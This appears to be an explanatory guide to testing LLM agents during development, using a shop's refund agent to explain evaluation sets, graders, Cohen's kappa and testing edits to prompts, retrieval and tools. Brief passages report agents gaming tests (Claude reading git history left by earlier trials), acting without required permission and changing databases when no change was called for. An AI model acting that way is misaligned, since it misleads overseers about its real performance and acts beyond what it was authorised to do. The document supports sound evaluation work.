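# Testing LLM agents during development and deciding which changes to release

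## What is being tested, and why test during development

An LLM agent is a large language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps. A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, sends the model a prompt, reads the reply and carries out any action specified in the reply, such as looking up an order, running a command or issuing a payment. The harness then adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. Companies use such agents to write software, research questions and answer customers.

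Few teams that maintain an agent train the model themselves. Instead, they edit the harness, which includes the prompt (the standing instructions that open every conversation), the tool definitions (descriptions of the actions the model may request), retrieval (the code that searches a document store and pastes passages into the prompt), memory (whatever the harness carries over from earlier steps or conversations) and the control code that runs the loop. Teams often release new versions. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week across five open-source coding agents, against 0.6 to 0.8 for two conventional developer tools. Many prompt edits are also by-products of other work. In *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of software repositories, 59.7% of the commits that changed a prompt were part of developing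 a feature. A developer who rewords an instruction while doing other work may not think of it as a change to the agent's behaviour.

### Why one sentence can act at a distance

A programmer can usually trace which parts of ordinary code depend on which, but can't count on doing so with a prompt. The harness joins instructions, tool descriptions and retrieved passages into one long text. The model's attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates words to one another, can draw on any of that text when the model produces the next word. A heading such as "Refunds" hints at where an instruction applies, but doesn't prevent the instruction from affecting other requests. Each step also builds on earlier ones, so a slightly different first tool call can change the rest of the conversation.

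Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, looked for this effect in a working agent that scores job advertisements from 1 to 5 for their fit with a candidate's background. They added one irrelevant entry to a rules file that several parts of the prompt share, then ran the original, this version and two others on 12 advertisements, three times each (144 trials). With the extra entry, the fit score rose by 0.17 on average (95% interval 0.03 to 0.31), and no recommendation changed. Adding 200 lines of unrelated text about recipes had no detectable effect. The evidence is thin because the study covers one model and one agent, the interval nearly reaches zero, and Lin and Liu chose to measure the score that depends most directly on the table they edited. The results suggest that such leakage can happen, but give very little indication of how often.

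Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, found much larger swings after appending a set of generic rules to the prompts of two small models. With Qwen 2.5, successful data extractions rose from 4 of 30 cases to 22, while acceptable answers with citations fell from 26 of 30 to 9. With Llama 3, the same rules slightly increased acceptable answers with citations, from 19 to 22. Commey ran each case only once, used largely synthetic cases, and tested models far weaker than those in current commercial agents, so the sizes of these effects probably don't generalize. Still, the rules helped or hurt depending on the task and the model, and nobody could have predicted which from their wording.

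### One refund request, taken apart

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support agent that handles refunds. The shop compares versions of the agent on a collection of 100 test cases, called an *evaluation set*. The current version passes 80 of them, at an average cost of $0.40 each.

In one of the 100, a customer writes that a $60 coffee grinder arrived broken nine days ago and asks for a refund. The test begins with an order record that shows the delivery date and a policy page that allows refunds within 30 days. To succeed, the agent must check the customer's identity and then issue one refund of exactly $60. The fixed starting state and the success criteria together make up a *task*.

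One attempt at the task is a *trial*. Model output varies from run to run, so two trials of the same task can end differently. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial: messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. The *outcome* is the state of the shop's systems when the trial ends, which can differ from what the agent reports in the transcript. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which defines most of these terms, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The agent should be judged by whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, a closing message that promises the grinder customer a refund doesn't count as success if the payments table has no new row.

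A *grader* scores the trial. It can be code that queries the payments table, a second language model that judges the tone of the reply, or a person. A task may need several graders. The sample refund task in Anthropic's guide combines a check of the ticket and refund records, a list of required tool calls, a ten-turn limit and a rubric that covers empathy.

Now a developer adds a sentence to the prompt that tells the agent to ask for the order number before doing anything else. The version in use is the *baseline*, and the version with the new sentence is the *candidate*. Both attempt the same 100 tasks. A task that one version passes and the other fails is a *flip*. For example, if the grinder customer doesn't have the order number at hand and the candidate keeps asking for it, the candidate fails a task that the baseline passed. The *promotion gate* is the rule for deciding, from all these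 results, whether to promote the candidate, hold it for more evidence, or reject it.

The score of 80 belongs to the model and the harness together, so a change to either can move it. According to Ben Sghaier and colleagues, users tend to blame the model when they notice that an agent has got worse after an update. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and concluded that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. An edit to the harness therefore deserves as much suspicion as a new model.

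### Testing each change rather than each release

Of the 157 open-source agent projects examined in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026), 87.3% had conventional software tests, but only 49.7% had evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-like checks (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that existing tests in ten large agents ran, on average, only 44% of the lines of harness code that depend on what the model returns.

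Ben Sghaier and colleagues held the model fixed and ran 35 releases of one coding agent, Qwen Code, on the same 50 programming tasks, twice each. Success rates showed no significant trend, but the agent's use of tokens, the units of text by which providers bill, rose from about 391,000 a task over the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones. One jump happened within a day, when release 0.1.5 used 52% more tokens than release 0.1.4 (329,900 a task against 216,600) and solved the same 26% of tasks. Every ordinary test passed because the software still worked, so better test coverage would not have caught the increase in running costs.

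That release included six changes. Ben Sghaier and colleagues read the code and attribute the rise to two of them, a rewrite of the search tools and a new way of handling tool output. Their inference is reasonable, but the two changes were released together, so a test of the whole release cannot separate their effects.

Testing twenty edits to the shop's agent together just before release would make the same problem worse. If the score dropped from 80 to 74, the team couldn't tell from the score which edits were responsible. They could remove half the edits, test again, and keep halving the group under suspicion. If a single edit caused the drop and results were perfectly repeatable, this would find it in about five extra passes over the test set. That is fewer passes than testing each edit separately, but the search is less reliable in practice because results vary between runs and edits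 to the same prompt can interact. The developers would also have moved on to other work by the time the search started.

The search also starts only if somebody notices that the score has fallen. If ten tasks flip from fail to pass and ten flip from pass to fail, the score is still 80, and the shop releases an agent that mishandles ten kinds of request it used to get right. Teams often look only at a single average, so they can miss this.

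A single average easily hides this kind of loss. Drawing on experience at Google, Mullen and Gunderman write in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026) that developers watch a composite benchmark score move by a few points and have no idea why. They see an evaluation suite mainly as a way to gain confidence that a prompt tweak, tool change or model upgrade did not make the agent worse overall, and only secondarily as a way to celebrate a 2% gain. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends retesting after any change to the prompt, knowledge base, tools or model, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds changes to retrieval ranking. This advice rests more on reasoning and on cases like Qwen Code's than on any comparison between teams.

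In practice, testing often falls short. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their products, 25.9% had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 70.4% left testing to developers as a side task. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that manual review was the most common method in its survey, but few teams could repeat that review every time they edited a sentence in a prompt.

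Automated testing also costs money. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *EarlyEval* that one pass over the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, cost $715 to $935 in June 2026, depending on the model. A development cycle can involve dozens of passes, and thirty would cost at least $21,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of roughly $800 for one agent on eight benchmarks. A pass costs the shop only $40, but testing twenty edits one at a time would cost $800, compared with $40 for a single test at the end.

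Testing also takes time. If a trial takes three minutes and ten run at once, the shop's developer waits half an hour for each result. The task set needs upkeep too. If the shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14, the grinder task still works, but a task about a delivery 20 days ago now has the wrong expected answer, and a correct agent will fail it until somebody rewrites it. Anthropic ended up with dedicated teams for the shared infrastructure, while product teams and domain experts write most of the tasks.

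Anthropic suggests starting with only 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, which it considers enough because early changes have large effects. Mullen and Gunderman favour quick checks of single actions, such as whether the agent searches the web when someone asks about today's weather. They also warn against blocking a change on one noisy run and prefer to track pass rates over batches of runs. A team can still test every change, as long as it doesn't base the decision on a single run.

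The two guides disagree about when to start writing evaluations. Anthropic recommends starting early, because writing them forces a team to decide what success means. Mullen and Gunderman see no point in evaluations until the agent is good enough for its developers to use in their own work. They may well be right about a rough prototype, but the disagreement hardly applies to an agent that already handles customers' money.

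### Regression suite and capability suite

The shop's 100 tasks serve two purposes, which Anthropic recommends keeping separate. A *regression suite* holds tasks that the agent already passes, so its score should stay near 100%, and a drop means that something broke. A *capability suite* holds tasks that the agent often fails, so a low score is normal and leaves room to measure improvement. The shop could start by putting the 80 tasks that the agent passed in the regression suite and the 20 that it failed in the capability suite, though a single pass is weak evidence and repeat trials would probably move a few tasks to the other suite.

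The batch of twenty edits left the total score at 80, but the split shows that the regression suite fell from 80 of 80 to 70 while the capability suite rose from 0 of 20 to 10.

Tasks "graduate", in Anthropic's term, from the capability suite to the regression suite as the agent improves. For example, an agent might have long failed at partial refunds on orders with several items. Once a better tool definition lets it pass those tasks consistently over repeated trials, the team moves them to the regression suite to check that the agent keeps the ability. The move lowers the capability score even though the agent is no worse, so anyone who plots that score over months has to record the transfers. The team also has to find new hard tasks, because a suite the agent passes at 100% can show only losses.

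### Ancestry and order of work

Most of these practices predate agents. Regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change to catch unintended effects, is long established in software, as *CASPER* (2026) notes in adapting it to language models. Continuous integration added the practice of merging small changes often and testing each merge automatically. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) applied this to trained models and had to deal with the effort of labelling test data. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) set out staged readiness reviews, with a shared "golden dataset" used to compare successive models. In conventional software, a single failed regression test indicates a regression, but *CASPER* follows earlier work in looking for regressions in groups of related cases, partly because a language model's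 answers vary.

To test a change, the team first builds the evaluation set, then runs the baseline and the candidate on it. Someone reads the failures before the team relies on the score, since a failed trial may be the grader's mistake. The team then judges whether the remaining difference is larger than chance would produce and applies the promotion gate, which covers safety and cost as well as behaviour. A candidate that passes goes to a small share of users first, because some changes that passed their tests have still gone wrong after release.

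*CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose candidate versions go through similar stages of testing. A simulation test checks whether the agent completed the required steps, produced the required change of state, and avoided prohibited actions. Every decision in the resulting transcripts is then inspected for bad service or policy breaches, which can occur even when the outcome is right. A candidate that passes both stages serves part of the live traffic while the current version serves the rest, and the two are compared mainly on user satisfaction.

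## Building the evaluation set and its graders

### Collecting and writing tasks

The easiest tasks to find are past failures. Anthropic suggests drawing the first 20 to 50 tasks from the checks developers run by hand before each release, then from the bug tracker and support queue, starting with the failures that hurt users most. Jarmak, writing about coding agents, would begin with only five to ten. Each task should represent a serious failure, a job the agent does often, or a conversation that can't be judged by its final answer alone. Ten near-copies of the broken-grinder case would add little to the shop's set.

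Suppose the shop's accountant reports that a customer received two $35 refunds because the payment tool timed out and the agent called it again. To turn this into a task, a developer saves the customer's message, the order record from before the refunds, a payment tool that times out once, and code that counts the refunds in the payments table. Jarmak advises keeping these parts together under a version number. Changing any of them creates a different task, so scores from before and after the change can't be compared.

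The success criteria need the most care. Anthropic's test for a criterion is whether two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on a trial. They could disagree about whether an agent "handles the complaint well," so a better criterion is "issues exactly one refund of $35."

Sometimes experts disagree because the policy is ambiguous. If the shop allows refunds "within 30 days" without saying whether the count starts at purchase or delivery, they can reach different answers about an order placed 33 days ago and delivered 28 days ago. Two trials of the same agent can differ for the same reason. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) audited two parts of τ²-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Tasks with gaps like this lowered scores by different amounts for different models and made every model less consistent across repeated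 trials. Cao recommends auditing the policy before anyone writes the expected answers. In this example, the shop would have to reword its refund page to say when the 30 days start.

The agent also needs a way to find out everything the grader checks. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, a capable agent can fail through no fault of its own.

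A reference solution, a known correct result that should pass every grader, catches many of these mistakes before any agent runs. For the grinder task, it could be a short script that looks up the order, verifies the customer and refunds $60. If the graders reject it, the task or a grader is broken. A deliberately wrong solution, such as one that refunds $600, is also worth running, because a grader that accepts everything would accept the reference solution too. When a strong model fails a task in all of many trials, Anthropic first suspects a problem with the task.

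Each trial should start from a clean copy of the environment. If one trial of the grinder task leaves its refund in the payments table, an agent that does nothing in the next trial will still pass, because there is exactly one refund on record. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (a log of code changes) left by earlier trials. Trials that share a machine can also fail together if it runs out of memory, even though the agent did nothing wrong. The tested agent should otherwise work much like the live one.

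### Cases where the agent should hold back

If every task in the shop's set ended in a refund, an agent that refunded everybody would score very well. Anthropic had to deal with a similar imbalance when it built web search evaluations for its Claude.ai assistant, because a set made up only of questions that need a search favours a model that searches for almost everything. The team therefore included questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the evaluation. The shop's set likewise needs customers whose 30 days have run out, customers who have already been refunded, and customers who only want to know how refunds work.

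An evaluation set with few requests that the agent should refuse can hide a serious fault. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench and counted how often they changed the database when the task called for no change. Without extra safeguards, they did so in 58 of 300 airline conversations but only 2 of 240 retail ones. The retail tasks contain comparatively few requests that the agent should refuse, which Im suggests may explain the difference.

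### When to start writing evaluations

Anthropic also recommends writing tasks for planned abilities before the agent has them, then improving the agent until it passes. When a new model comes out, rerunning these tasks quickly shows which planned abilities have become feasible.

In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) generally advise against the practice. They argue that language models can fail in too many ways for anyone to predict, so a team should study its agent's errors first and write graders only for the errors it finds. Otherwise it may spend effort on measurements unrelated to quality. They make an exception for constraints the team knows in advance, such as never mentioning competitors. Mullen and Gunderman want developers to use the agent themselves first, then build tests from one recent mistake at a time.

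The positions differ less than they seem to, because Anthropic also takes its first tasks from real failures. All three are based on experience rather than on a comparison of teams that started early with teams that started late. Starting late can still work. Anthropic gives the example of Bolt, which already had a widely used agent when it started on evaluations and built its evaluation system in three months.

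The right approach probably depends on how much a team can know beforehand. Mullen and Gunderman write about coding agents, which developers can use all day in their own work. The shop's developers seldom have a broken grinder to return, so they would learn less from using their own agent. But the refund rules are written down before anyone builds the agent, so the developers can write tasks about single payments and identity checks first. Husain and Shankar's exception seems to cover these tasks. Confusing explanations are much harder to foresee, so the shop would do better to read real conversations before writing a grader for them. If the shop plans to offer partial refunds next quarter, writing those tasks now would force somebody to decide whether the delivery fee counts.

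### Code, model or human graders

A few lines of code can check a payments table at almost no cost and give the same result every time. Code is a poor grader when a task can be done correctly in many ways. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic graders with expert labels on more than 1,300 web-agent transcripts and found that rule-based graders rejected many runs that the experts accepted.

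A model grader can handle unexpected wording and judge whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. But it costs more than code, its verdicts can vary between runs, and it needs to be checked against human grades. People are the usual standard, but they are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), by Wang, Gu and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on whether a phone agent had completed its task.

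Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, with models where necessary, and with people mainly to validate the other two. Jarmak is stricter about using code, arguing that when code can check a point exactly, a model's grade adds cost and variation but no information.

When a model grades the agent, Anthropic suggests using a separate grader for each quality and letting graders answer "Unknown" when the transcript doesn't contain enough evidence. It also favours partial credit, since an agent that verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Several narrow pass-or-fail checks can record that difference without a vague five-point scale. The shop could store separate results for identity, amount and explanation, and count the task as passed only if the agent passes all three.

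### Grading the outcome or the path

Anthropic warns against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid solutions that nobody anticipated. It says that grading what the agent produced is often better. Mullen and Gunderman's weather test instead fails any agent that doesn't call the search tool, regardless of its answer.

Checking an agent's tool calls and checking its final result can both be right, depending on the task. Without a search, an agent can only guess at today's weather, so a correct answer would be luck. Anthropic's sample refund task also includes a list of required tool calls. For complex tasks, however, Mullen and Gunderman advise against a fixed sequence of calls and prefer looser checks of the result.

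Checking only outcomes can miss many violations of procedure. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that act on behalf of patients. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those 921 they broke at least one procedural rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes most often (81.6% of runs) but broke a rule in 36% of those successes, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A team comparing the two models on outcomes alone would miss this difference. As *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) points out, outcome scoring gives an agent that bypasses authorization the same score as one that follows every step.

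Not every rule violation should fail the task, though. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 τ²-bench transcripts with perfect outcome scores and found a procedural violation in 48 of them. In 11 instances the agent had done arithmetic without calling the calculator tool, and the sum the paper quotes as an example was correct.

A path check is justified when the step is a requirement in its own right, or when the agent can't reliably get the right answer without it. The shop has to know that the agent verified the customer before it issued a refund, because a payment to an impostor looks the same in the payments table as a payment to the customer. It has no reason to care whether the agent read the order record once or three times. (Tests that try to provoke unsafe actions need stricter rules, which a later section sets out.)

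### Checking a model grader against people

Suppose the shop wants a model to grade how well the agent explains its decisions. Two support staff label 100 transcripts separately, without seeing the model's grades, and then settle their disagreements. If they disagree often, the criteria need rewriting before anyone tests a model against them. Jarmak recommends keeping these transcripts out of the grader's prompt and examples, since otherwise the grader could copy answers it has been given.

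The shop then compares the settled labels with the model's verdicts. Jarmak works through an example with these counts:

| | Staff pass | Staff fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model passes | 85 | 5 (false passes) |
| Model fails | 5 (false fails) | 5 |

The model agrees with the staff on 90 of the 100 transcripts, but it passed five of the ten that the staff failed. Because the staff failed so few, a grader that passed every transcript would also agree with them on 90.

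Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement would arise by chance. Here the staff and the model each pass 90% of the transcripts. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually achieve:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

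A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The grader that passes everything gets 0. If the staff also passed everything, kappa would be undefined, because the sample would contain no failures to detect.

In *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a model grader judged whether simulated customers had behaved plausibly in 100 conversations. It agreed with a human annotator on 77, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.142. The grader failed four of the ten conversations that the annotator had failed.

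Kappa depends on the mix of passes and failures in the sample, and it doesn't show whether the grader tends to pass bad transcripts or fail good ones. The team should therefore report the false-pass and false-fail rates next to it. In the shop's example, the grader passes 5 of 10 bad transcripts, a false-pass rate of 50%, and fails 5 of 90 good ones, a false-fail rate of 5.6%.

These rates affect any comparison between versions. If the true pass rate rises from 80% to 90% and the grader makes errors at the same rates on both versions, the measured score rises only from 85.6% to 90.0%, which is less than half of the true improvement.

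Ten bad transcripts are also too few for a reliable estimate, since a single verdict moves the false-pass rate by ten percentage points. Jarmak recommends including more failures and borderline cases in the labelled sample, then reweighting the results if the team wants an overall figure for live traffic.

### How model graders have done on agent transcripts

Im's study shows how badly an LLM grader can perform. Two agent models each attempted 90 tasks three times under each of four safeguard settings, producing 2,160 conversations. The main grader, GPT-4.1 mini, received the transcript and the tool calls but not the expected answer. Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the conversations, sampled and weighted so that the results represent all 2,160.

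When judging whether the agent had handled the task correctly, the grader wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%. By the human labels, about 43% of all conversations were failures, so the grader missed roughly nine in ten of them. Its kappa, calculated from these shares, is about 0.05. It gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations, so running it again would have exposed almost none of these errors.

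Adding the policy document to the grader's prompt barely helped, with false passes at 37.8%. A much stronger grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better without the policy, with false passes and false fails each at about 13% of conversations. With the policy, it became far too strict. It caught all 11 forbidden database changes in the labelled sample, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered entirely correct. A crude code check that tests only whether the database changed when it should have also caught all 11, and it failed 2 of the 55. It can't tell a $60 refund from a $600 one, so it can only supplement a check of the amount.

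The human labels have weaknesses too. One annotator was the study's author and the other worked at the same organization. Their kappa was 0.686 on task success but only 0.306 on policy compliance, even after they met to align their criteria. The main grader is an old, small model, so its miss rate of nine in ten probably doesn't apply to current models.

Other studies report much better agreement. Ma and colleagues had three annotators label 100 transcripts of tool-using agents and compared four model graders with the majority verdict. Kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.74 for the graders and averaged 0.78 between annotators. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), whose grader received notes written for each task, reports 0.84 to 0.92, but its samples were small and it counted ambiguous cases as agreement. In *ToolTurns* (2026), kappa was 0.68 for task success and 0.53 for dialogue quality.

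The gap is probably due to the information the graders were given. Ma and colleagues supplied each task's completion criteria and a list of the changes to the database, while Im's grader had only the conversation and, in some runs, a general policy. The studies also used different models and tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, a team that has written success criteria for every task has little reason not to give them to its grader.

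### When the grader or the agent changes

Graders built on different models can err in opposite directions. In Ma and colleagues' study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed only 2 of the 56 transcripts in which the agent had failed, but it failed 12 of the 44 in which the agent had succeeded. Qwen 3.5 leaned towards false passes. Wang and colleagues tested six grading methods with five models on 931 phone-agent transcripts, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Among the transcripts that at least four of five methods got wrong, 30 of 48 were false fails with GPT-5 mini, while 71 of 78 were false passes with Qwen2.5-VL. A team that replaces its grader's model therefore has to repeat the check against human labels, because scores can change even when the agent hasn't.

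Keeping the same grader doesn't solve the problem either, because its error rates can depend on which agent it is grading. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had four models grade the conversations of two customer-service agents. The agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71.1% of retail trials and the one built on GPT-4o in 62.0%, according to a check of the database's state. But GPT-6 Sol, one of the graders, put the GPT-4o agent 17.8 points ahead. Its written reasons suggest that it marked the Claude agent down for calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. The Claude agent did this in every conversation, although the policy forbids it, and the database check ignores that rule. The grader may have been right, but it applied a stricter standard than the one the developers meant to use for the comparison.

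Correcting the new version's score with the grader's error rates on the old version can make the comparison less accurate. When Li tried this on pairs of coding agents, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 points to 19.5. Adding more graders doesn't reliably help. In *GAUGE* (2026), the average of four model graders put 27 of 87 nearly equal pairs of agents in the wrong order, as many as the best single grader did.

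Li advises treating a difference between model-graded scores as a reason to investigate further. The team then draws at least roughly 40 tasks at random and establishes the true result for both versions on each. If people did all of this grading, the shop's staff would have to read 80 transcripts for every candidate, even with only 40 tasks. That is a good reason to have code grade the refunds and to use the model, and the people who check it, only for the explanations.

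## Checking a small change to a prompt, retrieval, tools or memory

The shop now has tasks and graders, so it can test its first edit, the new sentence telling the agent to ask for the order number first. Before running the test, the developer writes down the expected effects. The agent should issue fewer refunds against the wrong order, conversations may run a turn longer, and nothing else should change. A developer who waits until the results are in can invent an explanation for whichever score went up.

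Everything except the sentence then stays fixed: the exact model version, the sampling settings (which control how much the model's output varies from run to run), the tools, the grader and a snapshot of the orders and policy pages. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* lists document updates among the things that can alter behaviour without any visible change to the code. If somebody edits a policy page between two runs, the comparison tests two changes instead of one. For the same reason, the baseline should run again alongside the candidate, because conditions may have changed since it was last scored.

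The developer runs both versions on the same tasks and compares the results task by task. (A later section covers how many trials this takes.) Jarmak cites a study by Tank and Nama of nearly 6,000 runs, in which the best of the written procedures for agents outperformed the others mainly because they broke fewer tasks, which a net score would have hidden.

Jarmak also checks whether the agent used the edited component during the trial. In one of Jarmak's benchmarks, an agent spent 41 turns on a task without calling the tool under test. Such a task can still reveal side effects, because the tool's description is in the prompt even if the agent never calls it, but it can't show that the tool helps. Jarmak excludes these tasks from the estimate of the tool's benefit, using a rule the team sets before anyone sees which version won.

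Some edits only make sense together, such as a new refund tool and the prompt line that mentions it, so the team tests them as a single change.

The last step is to save the results with the versions that produced them. In Barking Iguana's blog post *Turning a Golden-Set Score Into a Deployment Gate*, which uses a support assistant as its example, the record of each run includes every individual response and the versions of the evaluation set, prompt, model, settings and grader. If someone asks three months later whether the June prompt edit caused a drop in the score, the team can look it up.

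### Prompt edits

New instructions often cause problems when the agent applies them in cases they weren't meant for. The order-number sentence may prevent mix-ups but still irritate a customer who only wants to know how refunds work. The most useful tasks therefore cover cases just outside the one the developer had in mind: a customer who has lost the number, one who gave it in the first message, and one with a general question.

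A developer can find out what each instruction in a prompt does through *line-by-line ablation*, which means deleting one instruction, running the evaluation set, restoring the instruction and repeating with the next. If the shop's prompt has 12 instructions, this takes 13 runs including the baseline and costs $520 with one trial per task. That is too expensive for every edit, but reasonable before a rewrite or after an unexplained drop in scores.

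A line in a prompt may be useful even if deleting it doesn't change the test results. Two lines may cover the same behaviour, such as verifying customers, so that the agent stops doing it only when both are deleted. A line about gift cards will also look useless if no test task involves a gift card. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier evaluation suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in the quality of Claude Code, its coding agent, and that Anthropic now runs broader suites for every change to the agent's system prompt.

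*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) measured the effect of removing text from an agent's prompt. Each version of the prompt ran eight times on each of 206 tasks, for 1,648 trials per version. The base model safely completed 61.65% of trials with the full prompt, 60.92% without the wording about using no more access than necessary, and 57.95% with a one-line prompt. The difference between the first two results is 12 trials and could easily be chance. The one-line prompt also lacked instructions about the interface, so the missing security wording can't explain all of the larger drop. A version of the model trained to use only the access it needed hardly changed, completing 97.63% safely with the full prompt and 97.39% with one line.

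Many software projects contain a context file of instructions, often called AGENTS.md, which the harness places in a coding agent's prompt. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which four agents ran with and without such files on 300 established programming tasks and 138 new ones. Files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the established tasks and 2 points on the new ones, differences that chance could easily explain, and raised cost by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' own developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which chance could also explain.

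The agents followed the files. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. A grader that checked only whether the agent obeyed its instructions would have scored these files highly. Each agent attempted each task only once, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the cost increase was large and consistent.

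*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) offers an explanation for results like these. It tested two agents with the guidance never provided, always provided or provided on demand, and found no effect on success. The agents failed because they couldn't write the fix, and information about the project didn't help with that. Before adding a line to a prompt, a developer should check that a missing instruction caused the failure.

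### Retrieval edits

After a developer changes how the harness splits documents, how it ranks them or how many passages it returns, the agent can fail because the right passage never reached the prompt or because the model ignored or misread it. Both failures produce the same wrong answer, so each trial should record whether the passage reached the prompt as well as whether the task succeeded.

Rerunning the failed tasks with the correct passage pasted in by hand helps separate retrieval failures from other failures. Suppose ten of the shop's 20 failures involve a policy page, and six of those ten tasks pass once the right page is in the prompt. Better search could then recover about six tasks at most, and the other four need a different fix.

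Studies disagree about where most failures occur. In *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a model with a small memory answered 300 questions. For 52.7% of them, the necessary fact never reached the model, and for another 12.7%, the fact reached it but the model still answered wrongly. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) examined 24 tasks that GPT-4.1 failed when it had to search for its tools but passed when it received the right ones. In half of these, the agent had found the right tools but then didn't follow its instructions. The first study used a small, old question-answering model and the second covered very few tasks, so neither split is a good guess for another agent, and a team has to measure where its own agent fails.

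The score with the correct passage pasted in is also the most that better retrieval can achieve. *Skill2Query* (2026) retrieved a written procedure for each of 747 questions and raised the accuracy of three models by 3.3 to 8.6 points over no procedure at all. Two of the models came within 0.6 points of their score with the correct procedure supplied, so better retrieval could have raised their scores very little. The models answered in a single step, though, and an agent working over many steps can search again or lose track of the task.

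*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) tested agents on 2,391 task instances where a transcript from an earlier task might help. An extra ranking step raised how often the agent received the matching transcript from 78.9% to 91.7%. Skipping this step and using the first search result lowered task success to 56.1%. Even with the ranking step, choosing the wrong transcript was not the main cause of the remaining failures.

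Retrieval scores still matter. When *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared several agents on the same questions, finding the right documents predicted a correct answer far better than any search habit did. But this is a correlation among research agents, whose job is to find documents. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) compared five retrieval methods and found that better ranking usually, but not always, improved task results. Retrieval scores are therefore useful for locating a fault, but only the task result can justify promoting the change.

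### Tool definitions

After an edit to a tool definition, the agent may pick the wrong tool (store credit when the customer asked for a refund), send the wrong arguments (60 instead of 6000 when the payment system counts in cents) or make calls it doesn't need. Code can check the transcript for all of these errors. The other tools must stay available during the test, because the agent's choice depends on the alternatives. The *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide* for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, forbids tests that restrict the standard set of tools.

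The wording of a tool's description strongly affects whether a model chooses it. In *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a tool server whose descriptions met the study's standards received 72% of selections against rivals with the same functions, compared with 20% for an even split. An agent may still fail the task after choosing a tool.

Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *AT-AT*, measured both. The team, based at Netflix, had a model rewrite the tools in a corrected version of τ²-bench while the customer-service agent stayed the same, then ran 30 trials of every held-out task. These are the results when only the descriptions changed:

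| | Success before | Success after | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.2% | 51.3% | 1.9 times as high |
| Retail | 77.0% | 74.1% | 2.1 times as high |
| Telecom | 29.5% | 31.2% | 2.9 times as high |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant, but all three cost increases were. DRAFT, which also rewrites descriptions automatically, significantly reduced telecom success from 29.5% to 25.6%.

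Ravichandran and colleagues did better when the model could also edit the tools' code. Telecom success rose significantly, to 36.8%, at no extra cost. Such an edit might make a tool return a customer's remaining data directly, so that the agent no longer has to subtract usage from the plan limit. But when they repeated the exercise with five different agent models, average telecom success fell from 41.4% to 40.7%. The improvement on one model was probably real, but it didn't hold on average across the five.

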